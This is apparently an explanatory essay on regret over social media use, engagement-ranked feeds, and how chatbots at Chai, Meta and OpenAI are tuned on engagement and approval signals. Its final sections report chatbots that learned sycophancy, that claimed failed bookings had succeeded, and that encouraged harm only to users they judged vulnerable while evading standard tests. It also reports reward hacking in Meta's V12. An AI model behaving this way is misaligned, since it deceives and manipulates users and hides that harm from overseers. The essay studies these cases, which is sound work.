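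Both of the studies that tested session duration found that it had some effect. Ahmed and colleagues cite the 2018 study by Lukoff and colleagues as having found that duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. But that study's analysis of meaning covers the type of use, the motive and the time of day, and does not test duration, so it does not conflict with the other two.

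Most sessions did not overrun by much. The average answer to the question about intended time was 4.19, just above the scale's midpoint of 4. The paper's figure of 81.3% for answers of 4 or higher includes everyone who chose the midpoint.

When sessions did overrun, some participants said they knew they had been scrolling for too long but carried on, including one who had a deadline and "just kept scrolling". Others said they lost track of time, like the participant who picked up her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had gone. A reminder of the time might help those who lost track, but the others already knew they had been scrolling for too long.

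### What else they could have been doing

If regret comes from comparing a session with an alternative, it should be stronger when the alternative is more valuable. In one of two tests of this idea, Ahmed and colleagues found that night sessions brought 0.30 points more regret than daytime sessions, after they adjusted for night sessions being longer. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.58. They also counted everything from midnight to just before 10 a.m. as night, so some of these sessions may have competed with breakfast or a lecture instead of sleep.

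Regret was also 0.18 points higher when people had come to social media straight from a productivity app, such as email or notes. The abstract presents this as a finding, but the plausible range was −0.09 to 0.42, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The interviews support the idea better. Participants most often attributed regret to sessions in which they were putting something off, and one said he felt the most regret when he knew he was avoiding a task at work. In these sessions, people felt from the start that they should be doing something else.

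But escaping isn't always regrettable. A customer service worker told Lukoff and colleagues that using his phone kept him calm after a caller cursed at him. A father of three used apps and games to relax because he couldn't leave the room every time things got hectic. Participants found such escapes more useful when they were angry or anxious than when they were bored or tired. A bored person at home in the evening may have more good alternatives than a worker who has just been shouted at and has to take the next call.

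### Whether the feed causes the regret

In all four studies, participants chose when to open an app and what to look at. The studies covered thousands of sessions but few participants, and asking the same 17 people more questions reveals only so much about people in general. Of Guo and colleagues' participants, 12 were women and 10 had a professional or doctoral degree, although their ages ranged from 18 to 54. Ahmed and colleagues recruited mostly at one university and only took heavy social media users, one of whom supplied 17% of the sessions.

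A more serious problem is that participants reported the intention gap after the session, in the same survey in which they rated their regret. Someone who feels bad about an evening on TikTok may conclude that she never meant to stay so long, even if she had no particular time in mind. Regret would then be at least partly responsible for the reported gap. Duration came from the phone's records, so regret could not distort it in this way. The comparison between 0.76 and 0.36 may therefore exaggerate how much more the gap matters than duration. Researchers could avoid this by asking people how many minutes they plan to spend when they open the app, then using the phone's records to measure how long they stay.

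Guo and colleagues' main finding about intention does not have this weakness, because participants gave their reason for opening the app before they used it and rated their regret in the evening. But having to admit to "no specific goal" when prompted several times a day might make a person regret sessions they would otherwise have forgotten.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody assigned the recommended content at random. A student who is tired and avoiding an essay may be more likely both to watch recommended videos and to regret her evening, whatever she does. Controlling for her stated intention removes only part of this problem, because "be entertained" could mean either a well-earned rest or an attempt to forget the essay.

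Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began, which gives some idea of how much regret depends on the situation. Using only phone data such as the time of day and earlier screen time, a model trained partly on a participant's own sessions could tell a more regretted session from a less regretted one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For people whose data was not used in training, the figure was only 54%. The 73% may be too high because the researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could have learned from some sessions that a particular day was bad and used that to predict regret for others on the same day.

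The researchers conclude that much of what shapes regret happens during the session. They may be right, but a weak prediction doesn't show this, because regret could also depend on things a phone's usage log doesn't record, such as an essay the user was putting off.

Even a perfect comparison between recommended and followed posts would not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because apps such as Facebook can also rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers would need to show two randomly assigned groups the same kinds of posts in different orders, then ask both groups about regret. To measure the effect of recommendations, they would need to remove recommendations for one group and leave the rest of the app unchanged.

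Some experiments bear on regret, but only indirectly. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) compared an app with infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts as the user moves down the page, with a version meant to reduce mindless scrolling by making people react to each post before they could see more. The same paper cites research in which hiding YouTube's recommendations gave people who were using the site to learn a greater sense of control. That is encouraging, because people who feel in control probably stay longer than they intended less often, but it doesn't directly show that they have fewer regrets.

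Ahmed and colleagues describe another field experiment, in which 280 people used a tool that made them wait briefly before an app opened and let them change their minds. Over six weeks, they opened the apps 57% less. This suggests that many visits were not worth even a short delay, but it does not show whether people regretted the remaining visits less.

Obstacles of this kind can also irritate users, which makes it harder to learn about the feed itself. *Design Frictions on Social Media* recommends letting users switch back to infinite scroll to reduce frustration. Some of Ahmed and colleagues' participants ignored or bypassed their screen-time limits, and one sometimes scrolled even more when an app told him to stop. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) studied 72 people for a week to see how their situation affected whether they heeded or resisted interruptions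 to infinite scrolling. An experiment that only showed fewer recommended posts would avoid much of this problem, because it would add nothing for users to click through or resent.

The observational evidence is strongest on why people started a session. Two studies, seven years apart and using different measures, recorded people's reasons at the time of use. Both found that aimless use was the least satisfying and that browsing social media compared badly with communicating. People regret a session least when they started it to message someone or get something done, even if they scroll for a while afterwards. They are more likely to regret it when they started it for no particular reason, saw mostly recommended posts or comments, and feel that they stayed too long. Engagement ranking plausibly makes such sessions more common, since recommended content takes up more of the screen as an Instagram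 session goes on, but these studies can't show how many would have happened anyway. This pattern makes it especially important to know whether people come to chatbots with something to do.

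## Why maximising engagement can lower users' own valuation

In the session studies, people regretted a visit more when they felt they had stayed longer than they meant to. A company that ranks its feed by engagement can lengthen such visits without realising it, because it records how long people stayed but not whether they were glad they did. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen even at a company that wants its users to be happy.

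### A user in two minds

In the model, a user looks at posts or videos one at a time, and two parts of her mind share control. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of her. *System 2* is reflective and considers how the whole visit will go. The paper compares her to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps while half hoping the host will move it out of reach.

Four numbers describe her visit:

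- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, she goes on to the next item automatically. The paper calls this quality "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- v is the average value of an item that system 2 wants.
- W is what she gives up by looking at one more item, such as a few minutes of sleep.

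If an item doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether she stays.

To work out how long she stays, we first count the items she wants. She looks at one, and with probability q she wants another, which puts her back where she began. The expected number of wanted items, L, is therefore 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q).

System 1 makes no difference during this stretch, because she would have stayed anyway. Once she has had enough, there is still a chance p that the last item appealed to system 1. In that case she sees an item she doesn't want and runs the same risk again. The expected number of unwanted items, R, is p(1 + R), which works out as p/(1 − p). Adding the two gives:

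expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Only wanted items have value, but every item costs W, so:

net utility = v/(1 − q) − W × expected session length

(One sentence in the paper gives the chance of having had enough as q, but the formulas use 1 − q.) Net utility is what the visit is worth to system 2, minus what the time would be worth spent elsewhere. The model assumes that system 2 can estimate this in advance, and that the user doesn't open the app if the estimate is negative.

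Suppose that a wanted item is worth 2 and that each item costs 1.

| p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | −4, so she stays away |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the average session from 5 items to 9 but lowers the visit's value to her from 5 to 1. At 0.9, a session would last 14 items and have negative value to her, so she stays away and her engagement drops to zero. The paper likens this to going "cold turkey" and suggests that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

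The company gets its longest sessions by stopping just short of that point. In this example, p is then 5/6, and she looks at 10 items on a visit that is worth nothing to her overall. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

But sessions can also reach 10 items because the content satisfies people for longer. In the last row of the table, she wants all 10 items and the visit is worth 10. A company that recorded only session length would see the same rise in both cases, from 5 items to 10.

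The unwanted items are the model's version of the intention gap. Only these items leave the user worse off, which fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the gap predicts regret better than session length does. In the model, someone can also regret part of a visit without regretting the whole. In the nine-item session, the user would have been better off leaving after the fifth item, but she still gains a little from opening the app. This may explain why so many people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues wanted to cut their use and still thought that their phone improved their life.

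### What the company can choose from

Companies control p, q and v only indirectly, through choices such as the topics of videos and whether the next one plays automatically. Each choice produces its own combination of the three numbers, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of combinations available to a company its *content manifold*. One company may be able to lengthen sessions only by making its videos more moreish, while another can do it by making them better.

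The parameters often change together. Suppose that more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, so that v is 2 + p, while q stays at 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and increases net utility from 5 to 6.5. Raising p further to 0.9 lengthens the session to 14 items but reduces net utility to 0.5. Some moreishness is good for this user, but the company could not tell from session lengths where to stop raising p.

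Content can also be too long. The paper proves that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the latter if one short video would have been enough. If q rises to 0.9 but v falls to 1.2, the user watches 10 items instead of 5, and her net utility drops from 5 to 2. She might not notice the loss, because she wanted to watch every item.

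This can happen without ill will. The host who keeps refilling the bowl of crisps is trying to please the guest, but takes her eating as proof that she wants more. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to improve people's feeds would make the same mistake if they had only clicks to go on. A company that sells advertising has a further reason to prefer long sessions, but this is left out of the model to show that the problem would remain without it. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, however, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible.

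The paper suggests several ways for a company to find out which situation it is in. It could ask people how they felt about a session and compare their answers with its length. If p is larger than q, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, because the extra items in a very long session are mostly unwanted. The company could also count how many people visit, since longer sessions among fewer visitors would be a bad sign. Or it could suggest a break during the session. People who still want more will carry on, while people whom only system 1 was keeping there get a chance to leave. Autoplay should do the opposite, by making system 2 less likely to regain control.

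*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to study whether users could correct the feed themselves by ignoring what they don't value. Suppose that distracting videos hold a woman for 20 minutes on average and useful ones for 5, and that she always accepts the useful ones. The distracting videos bring the company more viewing time unless she turns down more than three-quarters of them. Each time she turns one down, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a small extra signal of disinterest, such as one more click, makes correcting the feed much easier.

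In practice, few people use such controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 experts, including staff from seven large platforms. Most of the platforms reported that only a few per cent of users adjusted their feeds beyond choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document cited in the paper, 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to switch the option on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

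The model simplifies real feeds by treating every item as a draw from the same pool, although Guo and colleagues found that recommended posts took up more of the screen as an Instagram session went on. The model also doesn't establish how moreish any real feed is. That would require evidence that what people engage with differs from what they want on reflection.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

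The most direct evidence comes from Twitter, now X. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

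Participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). They made readers angrier, though also a little happier.

Yet engagement ranking has a large effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with ranked feeds. Overall, people barely preferred the ranked tweets to the recent ones, though one might expect a much stronger preference if their use reflected what they wanted.

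This is evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that the ranking made Twitter worse for its users overall. Across all tweets, the ranking still did slightly better than showing the newest first. The clear shortfall was in political tweets. Participants were also judging single tweets, and someone could want to see every tweet in her timeline and still regret spending two hours on it. In the model's terms, their answers give some information about v but very little about p.

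Some forms of engagement seem to reflect people's considered views better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. The values in posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking favoured when selecting from those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

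The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not. People may reply to something because it annoys them, and under the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's system therefore learned to show people more of what they objected to. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be only about 65 of the 961 engagements analysed, from 149 people. The researchers also did not test whether replying to such posts changed what people saw next.

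The same kind of gap appears in news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they put together for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than random selections did.

But people don't always regret what they click on. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham separates low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, bad language and partisan speech. Low-quality posts attract engagement but tend to drive users away in the long run, whereas sensitive posts often keep them. Platforms that asked users directly about sensitive posts were often disappointed to find that users felt fairly positive about them. So when a company or critic dislikes a popular post, that isn't evidence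 that its readers regret it.

### Ranking by what people say they want

An alternative to ranking by engagement is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and making a new timeline from the 10 that the participant most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. The new timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

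The new timeline's drawback was that it reduced partisanship almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also showed less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets.

Nobody used the new timeline, so the simulation can't show whether people would have spent less time on Twitter or regretted it less. The set of tweets to choose from was also narrow, since Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of them.

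*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) showed people alternative feeds. When the instructions for the feed came from an interview about what they wanted to see, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. When the instructions came from a structured form, people were about evenly split. This suggests that how a company asks people what they want matters a good deal, and that even after an interview, a sizeable minority prefer the baseline.

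Surveying users has other limits. Platforms can ask only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts, so they train models to predict the other answers. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions correlated only weakly with users' actual answers, at about 0.2. The wording of the answers also matters, because users readily rate most posts as "worth your time". YouTube therefore offered mostly favourable answers, up to "absolutely outstanding", so that viewers could distinguish a good video from a very good one.

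*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) argues that a recommender would need more than perfect knowledge of what people value to serve them well, because people don't always choose what they value. One of the three researchers, for example, once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. In the paper's model, each option has *enrichment*, the value a person gets from it, and *temptation*, its immediate appeal. People choose by a mixture of the two, and they can always choose something outside the app.

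Suppose a man gives enrichment and temptation equal weight when he chooses what to do. A documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, an average of 5. A game on his phone scores 1 and 10, an average of 5.5. If the service recommends only the documentary, he plays the game and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends a decent comedy that scores 5 and 7, an average of 6, he watches that and gets an enrichment of 5. But for a student who should be revising for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues say this reasoning applies better to services like YouTube, where people pick what to watch, than to feeds like X, where they see almost everything the system recommends.

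Companies have more reason to rank by something other than engagement if doing so doesn't lose them users. The evidence on this is mixed but somewhat encouraging. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran a similar test in reverse, removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues report both results, which are what one would expect if people gradually learn what a visit is worth and adjust how often they come. The results also show how a test lasting a week or two could favour the wrong version.

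These tests used measures of quality rather than users' own answers. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey-based predictions was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Milli and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the evidence when they cite the workshop as having found that such surveys can improve retention.

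Users can also have a worse experience with a feed that other people consider better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people. The rankings promoted posts that the researchers expected to inform people or reduce political hostility. On average, they reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants disliked political opponents slightly less, but also reported slightly worse experiences. Most of that decline in experience came from two versions, one that added news and one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these versions may have displaced posts that people found valuable. The experiment covered only desktop computers,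 so the effects on total use might have been different if it had included phones.

### Other explanations of regret

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, regret comes from a conflict between two parts of the mind during a session. Habit, social pressure and a tendency to undervalue leisure in hindsight could also lead people to report regret in a survey.

In the model, nothing the user did yesterday affects what she wants today, so it leaves out habit, which the paper acknowledges may play a major role in overuse. If habit is the main cause, people should regret opening an app as much as staying on it, and a period of lighter use should make it easier to use the app less afterwards. Both predictions have some support. People in the session studies particularly regretted visits they began for no reason, and participants whom Allcott and colleagues had paid to cut back were still using the apps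 less after the payments stopped. But people don't necessarily regret their habits, and many enjoy reading a newspaper with breakfast. People can also form a habit of checking a chronological feed, in which case changing the ranking might not help them much.

Social pressure, as in the product market trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, gives people a reason to be on an app whether or not they enjoy it, but it doesn't explain very well why someone regrets an evening of watching strangers' videos. People regretted messaging less than almost anything else they did, and participants in the phone experiment were willing to give up money to keep limits on their own use. If social pressure caused most regret, people would mainly regret the time they spent keeping up with friends, and such limits would be of little value to them.

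The trap explains why many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed used platforms they would have paid to remove from campus. The model cannot explain this, because in it nobody opens an app that leaves them worse off on average. In the model's terms, the trap lowers W, because an evening away from an app is worth less to a student whose friends are all on it.

The regret may also be mistaken, and the evening well spent. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of system 2 as the person's real ones, but system 2 could be too strict. A nurse who watches funny videos for an hour after a shift may badly need the rest, and count the hour as wasted only when she sees the washing-up. If regret is usually mistaken in this way, we should expect people to enjoy their sessions at the time and regret them more as the memory of that enjoyment fades. We should also expect them to regret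 an hour of television about as much, and to be less happy if they give up social media.

The evidence is against the last of these predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. So most regret is probably not just a failure to appreciate rest, though the nurse's could be. People's willingness to limit their own use doesn't settle the matter, because someone who undervalues rest afterwards may also undervalue it in advance. A better test would be to ask people to rate an hour on a feed and an hour of television, using the same wording for both, at the time and again the next day.

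## How chatbots are tuned on engagement signals

The first condition for feed-like regret over time spent is that the company tunes its chatbot on continued use, either by training it on engagement signals or by selecting the version people use most. A company can also prolong use through product design, such as adding notifications, without changing the model, but design alone doesn't count as engagement tuning here.

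Two makers of character chatbots have described their training and selection in detail. OpenAI has said less about ChatGPT, and much of that came after an update went wrong.

### Chai and the next message

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company got users to keep talking to these characters for longer. The company started with GPT-J, a small open language model, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.

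Next, Chai's team built a reward model from the app's logs. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message after it, so Chai didn't have to pay anyone to rate replies. The team left the chatbot itself unchanged. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

In A/B tests, this method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The team also tried a different label, based on the button users press to reject a reply and ask for a new one. They gave new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for 30 days. The figures are changes relative to having no reward model.

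| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest people. The paper's assumption that people talk for longer and come back more when they find the replies captivating doesn't fully explain this result. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would roughly predict it if some of the extra messages were moreish but not very valuable.

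Another explanation is that a reward model trained on requests for a new reply may have been better at avoiding bad replies, because such requests are direct complaints. The model that predicted only whether users would continue the conversation still brought back more people than having no reward model. Chai didn't ask users whether they were glad they had stayed.

### Meta's flywheel

Meta lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from its Llama 3.1 model. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight came between then and spring 2025. The stated goal was to improve "engagement breadth and depth".

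Training can't aim at this goal directly, because no formula connects a model's internal settings to how often people come back. Reward models stand in for the missing formula, and Meta repeated the following cycle to keep them up to date:

1. Meta releases a version and logs conversations with it.
2. Software filters the logs for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and limits any one character to 3% of the sample.
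3. Annotators judge replies, and engineers train reward models on those judgments and on users' behaviour.
4. The engineers fine-tune a new version on high-scoring replies, then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores further.
5. They check the new version offline and run a seven-day A/B test against the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

The main reward came from the annotators, who read a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. Even trained annotators often disagreed. In Meta's tests, reward models matched a single annotator's choices only about 60% of the time, compared with about 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

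Engagement signals record what users do, so an annotator's opinion isn't one. Meta brought users' behaviour into the training through two other models. One, called p(continue), predicted whether the user would reply within ten minutes. The other, p(thumb up), predicted whether the user would react with a thumbs-up. Meta used both to help choose the examples for fine-tuning. A model wrote several replies to a real user's message, the reward models scored them, and the best reply went into the training data if its score was high enough.

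The engineers decided against using these two predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could too easily exploit quirks in them. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery.

#### Breadth and depth

Behaviour mattered much more when Meta compared finished versions. Its two main measures were:

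breadth = average over all users of (days on which the user engaged ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement of all users ÷ number of users who engaged at all

lift = 100 × (new version's figure ÷ current version's figure − 1)

The report doesn't fully define "engagement" in the depth formula, but an appendix refers to a user's "total sends", which suggests that engagement is a count of messages.

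Suppose three people are in a seven-day test. Ana chats on six days and sends 80 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends 10, and Cem never opens the app. Breadth, the average share of days on which each person chats, is (6/7 + 1/7 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Depth, the number of messages per person who chats, is 90 ÷ 2, or 45. If Ben stops chatting, depth rises to 80 although nobody is sending more messages, while breadth falls to 0.29, so it helps to look at both.

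The results for the eight versions after the launch were as follows, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
| V9, September 2024 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| V10, September 2024 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| V11, October 2024 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| V12, November 2024 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
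| V13, January 2025 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| V14, February 2025 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
| V15, March 2025 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight raised both measures. Their own figures show only six, because breadth fell slightly for V8, and only four of those six had gains clearly larger than chance on both measures. Still, the largest gains are hard to dismiss. V13 increased depth by 19.4% while breadth also rose, so the increase in depth probably didn't come from losing people like Ben.

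A week is too short to show whether such gains last. Early gains could turn into losses, as in Facebook's test of its quality measures. For example, users might find a character exciting for a week but tire of it after three months.

#### The version that failed

Meta treated V12 as a failure. Before its release, a reward model scored V12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time in users' conversations, an unusually high share, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations held by staff and contractors. The engineers concluded that V12 had learned to score well on the reward model in ways that didn't carry over to real people. Consistent with this, depth fell by 2.9%.

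They then adopted a rule that a new version should win less than 65% of such comparisons. The rule may be too simple, because V14 won 68.1% of them in users' conversations and still had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V12 stood out for the wide gap between its two win rates.

Meta learned that V12 was worse by seeing that people used it less. A version that people used more and regretted using more would have passed the same test.

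#### Images and tone

Some of the gains came from new features. In V9, users could ask a character for a picture, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In V10, characters began to send pictures without being asked, whenever the model predicted that one would enrich the conversation. Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of V10's further 2.1% gain, although V10 also included other improvements. An unrequested picture is a little like a recommended post, since the user didn't go looking for it.

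The characters' tone also changed. Replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in V1 to 63% in V8. Replies free of preaching rose from 76% in V4 to 95% in V11, and in users' conversations the share of needless refusals fell from 49% in V9 to 20% in V15. (The report's text gives different figures for some of these measures, but describes the same trends.)

Most people would probably welcome fewer lectures and refusals, so part of the extra engagement may reflect a better product. The rise in positive sentiment is harder to judge, because a character that is cheerful about everything might be good company or might be telling people what they want to hear.

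Nie and colleagues describe Meta's characters as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they report no measure of wellbeing or regret. They tracked response length, emoji, refusals, adherence to the character's description, safety, and performance on mathematics and coding tests. The closest they come to recording a user's own judgement is the thumbs-up, which rates a single reply rather than the whole time spent chatting.

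The first condition clearly holds for these characters, because Meta used a prediction of the next message to choose training examples and judged each new version by how much people used it. It is less certain that the condition holds for the best-known companion apps, because Character.AI and Replika have kept their methods opaque, as Nie and colleagues point out.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

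On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily. OpenAI said that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

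In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, together with changes to memory and data freshness, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't say exactly what that main signal was.

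Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, and the offline tests looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A thumbs-up records approval, so training on it is not the same as training a chatbot to keep people talking. A/B tests come closer, because OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things they measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in their New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggest that usage weighed heavily. According to the passages in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the reporters spoke to more than 40 current and former employees and learned that the team in charge of ChatGPT's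 tone had found the model too eager to keep conversations going. The company overruled the team, they learned, because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the same investigation found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But it said OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

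How often users return is also an engagement signal, and probably a better one than session length, since people may stop opening an app that wastes too much of their time. But someone who asks ChatGPT about every meal may return daily either because it helps them or because they no longer trust themselves to choose what to eat, and a count of return visits can't distinguish between these reasons.

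The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies. ChatGPT showed people two replies and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. People involved credited these choices with much of GPT-4o's popularity, but early versions trained heavily on them did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users evidently liked something other than greater ability, perhaps a clearer style or more flattery.

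There is good evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on approval and considers return visits when it judges a version. None of these accounts describes a reward for longer conversations, so the case for the first condition is weaker than it is for Meta's characters. OpenAI's public statements don't rule that condition out, though, because they don't list every reward or release measure.

### What a chatbot can learn from feedback

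OpenAI caught its problem within days because nearly everyone could see it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback could teach a chatbot behavior that was harder to spot. They had a small version of Llama, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the process.

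The chatbot learned to do whatever earned approval. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage this behavior.

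Few real people would reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users approving of it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, which implied they were gullible or dependent, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It behaved well with the other 98%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

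Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about whether its bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

These results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they concede that one was unrealistic because harmful actions reliably made users happy. No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Given that short length, and because the reward was approval, the experiment can't show that a chatbot would learn to waste people's time. When the team tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly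 increase.

But the finding about the 2% matters for any company that judges a chatbot by averages. Suppose a company rewarded return visits, and a small group of lonely users came back much more often when told how much the character had missed them. By the same logic, the chatbot could learn to say this only to them. Average depth would rise a little, but the average wouldn't show which users the increase came from.

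### What another message is worth

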